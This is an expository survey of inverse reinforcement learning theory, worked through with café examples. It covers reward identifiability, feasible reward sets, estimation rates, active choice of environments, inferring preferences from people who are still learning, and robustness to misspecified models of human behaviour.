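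Another restriction is that rewards depend only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if both can follow from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. They prove that when the outcome of every action is certain, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Suppose someone spends each morning at one of two offices and each evening at one of two restaurants, so that no office is linked to a restaurant. With γ at 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward for every morning and subtracting 1 from the reward for every evening changes nothing they do, so we can't tell from their choices whether they enjoy work more than dinner.

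Adversarial IRL, a popular method that Fu and co-authors proposed in 2017, trains a neural network to separate the reward from the shaping. Kang finds that this separation is guaranteed only if the reward depends on the state alone, outcomes are certain, the states are suitably linked and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

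A more cautious observer can keep the whole set of reward functions that fit, called the feasible reward set. Metelli, Lazzati and co-authors have developed much of the theory of how to estimate it. For an optimal demonstrator, a reward function r belongs to the set if there are numbers v(s) such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)] for every state and action

and the demonstrator's own expected return equals v at the start. The inequalities mean that no policy can earn more than v, and the equality means that the demonstrator earns that much. Since all the conditions are linear, a standard solver can search the set even though it is infinite.

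The set always includes the reward function that pays the same for everything, so the observer still needs a rule for what to do. One option is to act well under the worst reward function in the set, and another is to use a kind of average. More demonstrators also help. Kim and colleagues, whose method discards any reward function under which a demonstrator exceeds their declared shortfall, show how far imperfect demonstrators can shrink the set. They scale rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions. If the declared limits are true, then under every remaining reward function the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible by at most

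min over mixtures of demonstrators of (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

Here d and d* are the shares of discounted time that the mixture and the optimal policy spend on each state–action pair, ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is the mixture's average declared limit. If a mixture spends 2% of its discounted time on the wrong state–action pairs, the differences add up to 0.04, and with an ε of 0.01 the bound is 0.05. In a problem with 500 state–action pairs the average reward is 0.002, so a bound of 0.05 is uninformative unless the reward is concentrated on a few pairs.

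A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if their declared limit is below α / Z, where Z is the number of state–action pairs already seen and α is the share of time the demonstrator spends on new ones. If 400 pairs have been seen and the demonstrator spends 10% of their time on new ones, the limit must be below 0.00025. This condition is demanding, but the set may shrink even if it isn't met. Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods can keep a fixed error on data for which their own bound is arbitrarily close to zero.

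### How fast an estimate improves

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) select from the set of compatible reward functions the one whose squared value has the smallest average, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action. Their algorithm estimates the demonstrator's policy and then calculates this reward function from the estimate.

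They assume that the demonstrator fits the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known λ and γ, that the policies under consideration give every action at least some minimum probability, and that the demonstrator's behaviour settles into a stable long-run pattern. The data are N consecutive steps, and τ is roughly the number of steps it takes to forget the starting point. If the policies under consideration include the demonstrator's own, the squared error is, with high probability and leaving aside logarithms and constants, at most proportional to

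λ² · τ / N

The rate is slower if the observer knows only that the values of actions vary smoothly across a continuous space of d dimensions. The squared error then falls as N^(−2k/(d + 2k)), where k measures the smoothness. With k at 1, 100 times as much data cuts the squared error by a factor of 10 in two dimensions, but only by a factor of about 2 in ten dimensions. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better for reward functions with a fixed potential.

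These bounds measure how far the estimate is from the selected reward function, not from the person's real one. If the person has the homeward reward and the rule selects a different one, more data brings the estimate closer to the one the rule selected.

### Choosing environments so that the reward transfers

If demonstrations are hard to obtain and environments are easy to change, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. A robotics laboratory can change the weight of an object much more easily than it can hire a skilled operator. In November 2026, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues published a method for choosing them in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They believe it is the first such method with a proof of how many demonstrations it needs.

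In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list, and the demonstrator performs the task there m times. The learner first cycles through the list until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. After that, it always picks the environment that would add the most to what it has learned. It measures this by calculating how much the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward function changed slightly in a given direction. If a change in some direction, such as a potential shaping, wouldn't affect behaviour in an environment, that direction can't be learned in that environment.

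The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit B on the length of the weights, and that the demonstrator fits the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known amount of noise. After n rounds, if the opening phase took at most half of them and m isn't too large, the loss in the worst environment on the list is, with high probability and leaving aside logarithms, at most proportional to

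D · U / (n · m)

where U is the number of independent directions that the environments can reveal between them, and D measures how noisy the demonstrations are for the information they carry. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. (The loss includes the bonus for randomising. For the reward alone, the earlier bound from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shrinks only with the square root.) The length of the list affects the opening phase but not this rate. If the learner simply kept going through the list, the analysis would guarantee only D · L / (n · m) for a list of L environments. With 100 environments and 10 directions to learn, that is ten times worse.

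For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term proportional to B² times how much behaviour there depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, so a robot trained only in cafés with ceramic cups can still fail at the stall with paper ones.

Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated demonstrators that fit the model exactly. In one test they used ten training environments, some much more alike than others, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured each method's worst loss across 1,000 new environments.

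| Method | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no opening phase | 0.126 |
| Active choice with the opening phase | 0.136 |
| Every environment in turn | 0.196 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 0.200 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.244 |

The best version skips the opening phase that the proof requires. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator, the opposite of what Ng and Russell's argument would suggest. In another test, with 100 mazes, active choice without the opening phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares they could reach were worth the same.

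## How the guarantee changes with the standard of success

Most proofs about inferring rewards assume that the demonstrator already knows what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) set out the problem of inferring rewards from someone who is still discovering them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out which guarantees are possible. In their example, the user of a film service samples several genres before finding that they like thrillers most. For the same record of choices, a guarantee can be easy to prove or impossible to give, depending on what counts as having learned the person's preferences.

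### Three standards and two kinds of learner

In each round the observer estimates the reward for every option from the person's earlier choices. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the error in three ways, listed here from the weakest standard to the strongest:

- Finding the best action: the error is the true reward lost by taking the option with the highest estimate. The estimates for the other options don't matter.
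- Matching the Boltzmann policy: the Boltzmann formula turns both the estimated and the true rewards into choice probabilities, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.
- Recovering the reward values: the error is the largest mistake in the reward for any option.

The last two differ most for options that the person rarely picks. Suppose β is 10 and juice is worth 0.5 less than coffee to the customer, but the observer thinks it is worth 1 less. With either value, the customer would order juice less than 1% of the time, so the divergence is only 0.006. But if the observer has the right reward for coffee, its reward for juice is wrong by 0.5.

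Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. A Boltzmann learner follows the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, but uses its current estimates of the rewards. The total error in those estimates over T rounds also grows more slowly than T.

A Boltzmann learner is generally not a no-regret learner. If the rewards for coffee, tea and juice are 1, 0.9 and 0 and β is 1, a customer who has learned all three perfectly still orders juice 16% of the time. Compared with always ordering coffee, they lose about 0.2 per order on average, and this average doesn't shrink as they place more orders.

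| Standard | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best action | Proved | Open |
| Matching the Boltzmann policy | Impossible | Open |
| Recovering the reward values | Impossible | Proved |

"Proved" means that the observer's average error per round shrinks to zero, and "impossible" means that no method can guarantee this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the same entries for single choices and for problems where actions affect what happens next.

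### Copying the last choice

It is easy to find a no-regret learner's favourite. In round 1 the observer guesses any drink. From then on, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the customer ordered last and 0 to everything else. The proof adds up the losses:

1. The first guess loses at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. In each later round, the observer's top drink is the one the customer ordered a round earlier, so the observer loses exactly what the customer lost then.
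3. Those losses add up to no more than the customer's own regret, f(T).

The observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T). If the customer's regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds, then after 1,000 rounds the regret is at most 31.6 and the observer's loss is at most 32.6, or about 0.033 per round. After a million rounds, the observer's average loss is at most about 0.001 per round.

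An observer who must give one final answer can name the top drink from a randomly chosen round, with an expected loss no higher than this average. Naming the drink that ranked first most often avoids the randomness but multiplies the bound by the number of options, giving 0.098 for three drinks and 1,000 rounds.

This is a guarantee about imitation, because a robot could copy the last order just as well without the estimated rewards.

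Where actions affect what happens next, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the agent copy the person's last action in each state, and they bound its loss by |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. The |S| term allows a loss of at most 1 for the first guess in each state, so the bound can't hold where a wrong guess can trap the agent. Suppose one door leads to a café and another leads to a cellar and locks behind whoever enters. A robot that has to pick a door before it has seen anyone choose may lose the reward of every later round.

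### Why the other rewards stay hidden

Suppose one customer's rewards for coffee, tea and juice are (1, 0.9, 0) and another's are (1, 0.1, 0). Both order coffee every day, so neither has any regret and their records are identical.

Let x be the observer's estimate of the reward for tea. The distances from x to 0.9 and from x to 0.1 add up to at least 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more. The observer's best estimate is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for both customers. Over 1,000 rounds, the errors for the two customers add up to at least 800, so the total for one of them is at least 400, whatever method the observer uses.

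The observer can't match the Boltzmann policy either. With β = 1, the first customer's rewards imply 44% coffee, 40% tea and 16% juice, while the second's imply 56% coffee, 23% tea and 21% juice. Any prediction has a divergence of at least 0.017 per round from one of these two distributions.

The missing information matters if the coffee machine fails half the time. Trying to make coffee is then worth 0.5 on average to both customers, but the first would rather have tea and the second would rather try for coffee.

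Having the customer try everything first doesn't necessarily help. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner who picks options at random for a while, then commits to the one with the best average. With 1,000 rounds, the random phase might last about 100. A customer who orders this way is a no-regret learner, but their random orders don't depend on how much they like the drinks, so the record shows an observer only which drink won.

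Guo and colleagues do recover the reward values when the observer knows how the customer learns. Suppose a customer's enjoyment of each drink varies from day to day. They try the drinks in turn, and drop one when its average falls behind the best by more than a set margin. After n tries of each drink, the margin is

2 · √(2 · ln T / n)

The observer knows this formula, so they can use when the customer gives up on a drink to estimate how much less the customer likes it than the best one. If T is 1,000, a customer who drops juice after 100 tries likes it about 0.74 less than the best drink, and one who drops it after 400 tries likes it about 0.37 less. Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for learners who favour options they have tried less often.

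They also prove that no method can reduce the error in an option's reward faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the person tries it. Efficient learners soon stop trying bad options, so their choices reveal little about those options' rewards. In the standard version of these learning methods, n grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Halving the error takes four times as many tries, which means watching T⁴ rounds instead of T, or a trillion rounds instead of 1,000.

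An observer who can pay the customer doesn't need to know how the customer learns. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the observer starts by offering the same payment for every option. After each round, the observer lowers the payment for the option the customer chose and raises the others, keeping the total the same. On average, the payments approach the point where reward plus payment is equal for every option. For the customer with rewards (1, 0.9, 0), those payments are 0.63 for coffee, 0.73 for tea and 1.63 for juice. For the customer with rewards (1, 0.1, 0), they are 0.37, 1.27 and 1.37. The observer can work out the rewards, up to an added constant, from the differences between the payments.

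Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for any no-regret learner, and that the number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε² for a permitted error of ε. But the learner must keep their regret low even while the payments change, whereas the two coffee drinkers only had to choose well from a fixed menu. The method also assumes that the observer knows how much a payment is worth to the person compared with a drink.

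### Learning from continued mistakes

A Boltzmann learner never stops ordering the worse drinks, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues can work out the rewards from each drink's share of the orders. Suppose β is 1 and the learner has ordered 440 coffees, 398 teas and 162 juices. The reward for coffee is then ln(440/398) = 0.10 higher than for tea and ln(440/162) = 1.00 higher than for juice. If the observer also knows that the three rewards add up to 1.9, they must be 1 for coffee, 0.9 for tea and 0 for juice.

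After n choices among |A| options, the error in the estimated rewards is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(2 / (β · κ)) · √(2 · ln(2 · |A| · n / δ) / n) + f(n) / (κ · n)

Here κ is the smallest share that any option has in either the record or the true Boltzmann policy. The first term covers the observer's error in inferring the customer's estimates, and the second covers the customer's own errors about what they like.

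For the customer above, suppose f(n) is √n, δ is 5% and the shares stay the same. After 1,000 orders the bound is about 2.1, which is useless because rewards only range from 0 to 1. After a million orders it is 0.08. If β were 5 instead of 1, juice would make up only 0.4% of orders and the bound after a million orders would be 0.82. The guarantee also doesn't cover the rounds before the customer has tried every option, and there could be many of those if the menu is long.

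The table lists a proof only for the strongest standard, but that proof also implies bounds for the weaker ones. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best one, which limits the loss from choosing the wrong action. A similar argument limits the divergence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, a simpler bound for single choices, in which the total divergence grows no faster than β · √(|A| · T). This bound would include the early rounds and wouldn't get worse when some options are rare.

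They also prove that a bound on the divergence would carry over to finding the best action, but the resulting guarantee is weak when two options are nearly tied. Suppose coffee is 0.1 better than juice and β is 1. An observer who thinks they are equally good and picks juice has a divergence of only 0.00125 per round but loses 0.1.

When actions have later consequences, the observer estimates the long-run value of each action instead of its reward. The proof assumes that the values in each state add up to a known total. Potential shaping, which changes rewards without changing behaviour, would alter these totals, so the assumption removes the ambiguity this creates without using data.

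### What the person's objective refers to

These results all assume that a person has a true reward function for the observer to find. Researchers often don't specify what this function is. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a substitute.

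Suppose a customer walks to the café for coffee on a Monday evening and finds that it closes early on Mondays. Coffee in the evening also keeps them awake, and if they thought it over, they would rather not drink it. Their objective could mean what they pursue through their choices, what they would choose given their own beliefs, or what they would endorse on reflection.

To find out what the customer's choices aim at, an observer looks for the reward function that best explains their behaviour in the world as it is. This requires a behavioural model and the assumption that people know the consequences of their actions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* points out that standard IRL makes a version of this assumption, namely that the person knows how much each action is worth. In this example, the assumption would lead the observer to conclude that the customer enjoys walking to a locked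 door.

Asking what the customer would choose given their own beliefs avoids that mistake, but the observer must instead assume that the customer's choices follow from their beliefs in a known way. One theorem about agents with a human advisor defines success by the advisor's beliefs. An agent that meets this standard will share the advisor's mistakes, though. To correct them, it has to separate what the advisor wants from what the advisor believes, and the advisor's behaviour may not show the difference.

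Suppose two people can each have tea at home, worth 0.5, or walk to the café for coffee. The walk itself is worth −0.3. The first person values coffee at 1 but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the café is open, so they expect the trip to be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2. The second values coffee at 0.5 and is sure that the café is open, so they also expect 0.2. Under the Boltzmann model, the two choose the café equally often as long as their beliefs stay the same. A robot that does what each would choose makes tea for both. If the robot knows that the café is open, it should tell the first person, because the trip is actually worth 0.7 to them, while the second is better off with tea.

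The observer therefore needs a model of the person's beliefs. The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences and false beliefs together from short sequences of actions. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover how much better a learner currently thinks one option is than another. They argue that, without further information, a learner's actions can't reveal anything else about the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues can learn more about the rewards because they assume that a Boltzmann learner's beliefs converge to the truth.

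Petriconi and colleagues study learners who choose each option with roughly the probability they assign to it being the best. The observer estimates these choice probabilities, for example from a batch of choices during which the learner's beliefs don't change. If the observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how much the rewards vary, they can also work out the learner's current uncertainty from how often each option has been tried. From the choice probabilities and this uncertainty, the observer can calculate how much better the learner believes one option is than another.

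Suppose a customer chooses coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, and their uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Under one version of the formula, based on the normal distribution, they believe coffee is better by 0.52. If the observer's estimate of the 70% is off by up to one percentage point, the estimated gap is still between 0.50 and 0.55. But if the customer chooses coffee 99% of the time, the same error means the gap could be anything above 2.05. The method therefore works only while the customer is undecided, and Petriconi and colleagues restrict their guarantee to rounds in which both options are reasonably likely.

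Inferring what the customer would endorse on reflection is harder still. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* suggests that an outcome is valuable to the extent that a person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. The observer hasn't seen this deliberation, so they must make assumptions about which choices the person would stand by. If a customer orders coffee on seven evenings out of ten and herbal tea on the other three, the tea orders could be deviations from a preference for coffee, or they could be the times the customer kept a resolution to avoid coffee.

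The choice of standard affects even the easy proof about copying the last order. Suppose the customer orders coffee every evening but, on reflection, would rate it 0.3 below herbal tea. By that standard, their regret after 1,000 evenings is 300, so a robot that copies them is guaranteed to lose no more than 301.

One possible assumption is that people give too much weight to immediate rewards, so their plans are better evidence of what they want than their impulses. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* models this kind of inconsistency. Suppose someone gives in whenever they pass a donut shop, but otherwise eats elsewhere. An observer who ignores the inconsistency may infer that they prefer donuts and treat the other meals as noise. If the observer accounts for it, they can infer that the person would rather eat elsewhere but finds donuts hard to resist. Taking a longer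 route to avoid the shop would be stronger evidence of this. Even so, the modeller decided that the plan counts as what the person really wants and the impulse doesn't.

The observer also has to assume that reflection would lead to a single answer. Arbital describes this as unlikely in many cases, such as how to balance one's own welfare against other people's. Without a single answer, a theorem has no standard for measuring error. Arbital's more modest proposal is to learn a person's short-term goals well enough to help them deliberate with fewer mistakes. This requires assuming only that these mistakes conflict with goals the person already has.

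## What is proved when the model of the person is unknown or wrong

The guarantees so far depend on a correct model of how the person behaves, and nobody has one for real people. An observer who doesn't know how rational a person is will probably choose a wrong model. A wrong model can lead to a wrong reward function, and a robot that maximises it can do serious harm. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these steps, and each theorem has conditions under which the step does not follow.

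### One diner, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that behaviour alone can't rule out very different explanations of it. If a diner declines dessert every evening, the obvious explanation is that the diner doesn't want it, but other explanations also fit. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

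| Planner | Reward for declining | Reward for eating | What the diner wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | No dessert |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Dessert |
| Indifferent: declines whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |

All three pairs predict the diner's behaviour perfectly. The same construction works for any policy. The reward can be 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, the same reward with its signs reversed, or 0 for everything.

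The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this by showing that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy. The diner could therefore love dessert, hate it or not care about it, and still behave the same way.

Watching the diner in more settings doesn't help, although it did help with potential shaping, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

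They then use a theorem by Everitt and co-authors to show how badly the agent can do because of this ignorance. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a robot must decide whether to bring dessert. If it always brings dessert, its regret could be 2, because the diner might value dessert at −1 and no dessert at 1. Tossing a coin limits its expected regret to 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

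### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits also produces the policy, because a program can simply apply the planner to the reward function. The pair's program therefore can't be much shorter than the policy's own.
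2. A few short instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. "Reward whatever the person does" is one such instruction.
3. The three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and takes one short instruction. So every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about as simple.

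Suppose the shortest program for the diner's whole policy is a million bits long, and each instruction takes at most 100 bits. Then every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and the three in the table take at most 1,000,300. If a true account of the diner's tastes and biases takes 1,010,000 bits, a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit practically excludes it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a true account does need many extra bits, but they state this as a conjecture. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An account of this bias has to specify how strong it is, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Researchers have also found that views on which choices are irrational differ between Americans and Indians and between people in the same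 culture, and can change after a person hears an argument. A policy doesn't settle these disagreements, so an account that does must contain extra information.

The proved part also requires a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the few instructions above are short, because somebody could invent a language in which the true account is a single character. Explanations that are "about as simple" can also differ greatly in probability. If reversing the signs takes ten extra bits, the same prior makes the reversed explanation about 1,000 times less likely. The prior might then make a sensible account more likely than its opposite, but it would still make the pairs in the table more likely than either.

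Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time leaves the indifferent pair just as simple. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone also favours the indifferent pair, since its rewards are all 0, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the rational pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow an explanation in which the diner is indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

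### What the observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't learn these assumptions from observation. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

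One possible assumption concerns how a person reaches a decision. Suppose Alice has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If an observer could see that Alice based her decision on her cards and not on Bob's manner, the first explanation would be more plausible. The observer would need to know which part of her thinking represents the cards, which is hard to identify in a human brain.

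The theorem rules out inference with no assumptions about the planner, but it doesn't show that the observer needs a complete theory of psychology. If we assume only that the diner chooses the better option more often than the worse one, an endless record of refusals shows that they prefer no dessert, even if we don't know how often they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions will be enough, given sufficient data.

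Even when a robot correctly separates a person's planner from their reward function, there is a problem: if it knows what the person wants and that they make mistakes, it can do better by taking the decision away from them. The café customer who orders the worse drink 27% of the time loses 0.27 per order on average, which the robot can recover by ignoring the order and bringing the better drink. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework has no term yet for self-determination.

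### Which wrong models are harmless

Assuming that people usually choose the better option leaves many details open. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the details are harmless. In their framework, the true reward function R* produces the person's behaviour through the true model, g. The observer assumes a different model, f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R_H that satisfies

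f(R_H) = g(R*)

The model f tolerates the error if every such R_H is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate also require that learning with f would yield an equivalent reward function if f were correct, and that the person never does anything that is impossible under f. Two reward functions are equivalent by their weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and by their stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

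Their main tool is a lemma showing that f tolerates g exactly when the real person behaves like someone who fits f but has a reward function equivalent to the true one. Suppose a customer has a β of 2, while the observer assumes 1. Coffee is worth 1 more than juice to the customer, who therefore orders it 88% of the time, and the observer infers a gap of 2. The inferred reward function doubles every gap, so it ranks policies the same way as the true one.

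| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise level, and others with no simple description | A wrong noise level only |

The optimal model fails because it treats every mistake as a preference.

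The Boltzmann model is much more tolerant under the weaker standard, where it needs only the kind of partial assumption that worked for the diner. But that assumption fails for some people. If someone gives in whenever they pass a donut shop, the observer would conclude that they should have the donut.

Under the stronger standard, the observer may assume the wrong noise level, but the person's true noise level must be the same everywhere. Suppose someone chooses carefully at breakfast, with a β of 2, and carelessly at dinner, with a β of 0.5. The better drink is worth 1 more at both meals. An observer who assumes a β of 1 infers a gap of 2 at breakfast and 0.5 at dinner. A robot that serves both meals still brings the right drinks. If it has time for only one, it will wrongly treat breakfast as four times as important as dinner.

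Even confusing two standard models of the person can change which policy seems best. Suppose the person can make tea at home, worth 1.9, or walk to a café, where coffee is worth 2 and juice 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, walking to the café for coffee is worth 1.8, so tea is better. A maximum-causal-entropy person also values having a choice at the café, which raises the value of walking to 2.08, so they walk 55% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes from this that walking is better, and a robot that acts on that conclusion loses 0.1 each time.

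### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of the three models tolerates a wrong belief about the dynamics, or a wrong discount factor except where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which behaviour stays the same under potential shaping or when rewards are redistributed among an action's outcomes. They expect most natural models to have this invariance.

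Take the person who can be at home or at the café, where sitting in the café is worth 1 per step and everything else 0. Their discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.5. The observer correctly assumes that staying at home and leaving the café are worth 0, and works out the other two rewards from the person's behaviour:

1. At home, walking is 0.9 better than staying. If V is the value of being at home, then V = 0.5 · V + 0.9, so V is 1.8.
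2. At the café, leaving is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Staying is 1.9 better, so being at the café is worth 2.8.
3. The reward for sitting in the café is therefore 2.8 − 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4, and the reward for the walk is 1.8 − 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4.

The observer has concluded that the person enjoys the walk. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 would give less weight to the later reward of being at the café, so they would need another reason to set out so often.

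This error does no harm if the robot stays in the same environment. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the robot uses the same wrong discount factor to infer the reward and to plan, the two mistakes cancel out, and the robot chooses whatever the person does most often, which is best. The same is true of a wrong belief about the dynamics. The theorems are about the reward function itself, judged under a single discount factor and a single set of dynamics, so they apply when somebody corrects only one of the two mistakes or uses the reward function in a different environment.

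### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

In their 2023 results, Skalse and Abate treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct optimal policies, but left the question open. Answering it required a way to measure the distance between reward functions.

Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but no decisions, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but can lead to opposite decisions. The longer analysis by Skalse uses a family of measures called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. They take three steps:

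1. Replace each reward function with a standard version, so that any two that differ only by potential shaping or redistribution become identical.
2. Divide each by its size, so that scaling has no effect. A reward function with a size of 0 stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the results. Skalse uses half the straight-line distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

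For a single choice, the first step subtracts the average reward. The two customers from the previous section, who both order coffee every day, have rewards for coffee, tea and juice of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). After standardising, these become about (0.47, 0.34, −0.81) and (0.81, −0.34, −0.47), and the STARC distance between them is 0.42.

STARC distances are useful because they limit regret. Write J₁(π) for the value of a policy under the true reward function R₁. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because the learned reward function R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. Then

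J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the STARC distance, the maximum and minimum are over all policies, and U is a constant for the environment. Skalse also proves a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

The second customer is indifferent between tea and a lottery with a 10% chance of coffee and a 90% chance of juice, so a robot that serves the first customer using the second's rewards may replace the first customer's tea with that lottery. In this worst case, the first customer loses 0.8 out of a possible 1.

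The answer to the open question is no. Skalse proves that if the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. Like the proof for moving to a new environment, this one relies on the fact that potential shaping can be arbitrarily large.

### Small errors in the observed behaviour

The person may behave slightly differently from the model in ways not tied to a particular parameter, or the observer may have too few records to estimate the behaviour exactly. Skalse proves that a model can handle all small errors of this kind if and only if reward functions that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. Models never have this property if behaviour changes continuously with the reward function.

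The counterexamples involve people who are nearly indifferent between their options. If β is 1, a customer orders coffee 50.025% of the time when coffee is worth 0.001 more than juice, and 49.975% of the time when juice is worth 0.001 more. A tiny error in the record can make the observer confuse these two customers, whose reward functions have a STARC distance of 1. But the robot's mistake reduces the customer's reward by only 0.001 per order. The distance is large because STARC measures loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst choices, which is itself only 0.001 per order here.

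Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because two large rewards, such as 100.001 and 100, can still differ by only 0.001. It would help to know that the rewards differ by some minimum amount. If one drink is better by at least 0.5, the customer orders coffee either at least 62% of the time or at most 38%, so a small error can't make one case look like the other.

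### When the negative theorems lapse

Since these theorems cover the worst case, it is natural to ask whether better assumptions would avoid them. Skalse considers several.

Knowing something about the person's true reward function isn't enough by itself, because when the model has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but can lead to very different decisions. Having the algorithm favour some reward functions over others isn't enough either. If two reward functions at a distance of 1 produce the same record, the algorithm must give the same answer for both, and that answer is at least 0.5 from one of them.

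Some negative results no longer apply if the true reward function belongs to a known, restricted set and the algorithm only returns members of that set. For example, the proof about wrong dynamics fails if rewards can't depend on how an action turns out. Even with this restriction, the Boltzmann model preserves the whole ranking only if the error has the same effect as a wrong noise level. The proof about discount factors also fails if only a single transition earns any reward, but then the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

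The restriction may also be probabilistic. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of being in the set, and the algorithm searches the set first, any guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability. The designer then has to justify the 95% using more than the person's behaviour.

### The case for this kind of theory

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse (2025) argues that powerful AI systems need quantitative safety guarantees with explicit assumptions that others can check, and that testing alone can't provide such guarantees. Skalse asks which methods of learning rewards lead to a good enough reward function, how sensitive these methods are to wrong assumptions, and how to optimise a reward function whose error has a known limit.

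Skalse argues that reward functions are worth studying even though language models learn mostly by imitation, because imitation keeps a system close to what people already know how to do. A chess program that learns only from human games might become slightly better than the best players by combining their strengths. To invent new strategies and completely outclass them, it needs something like reward maximisation. Skalse expects the same in other fields.

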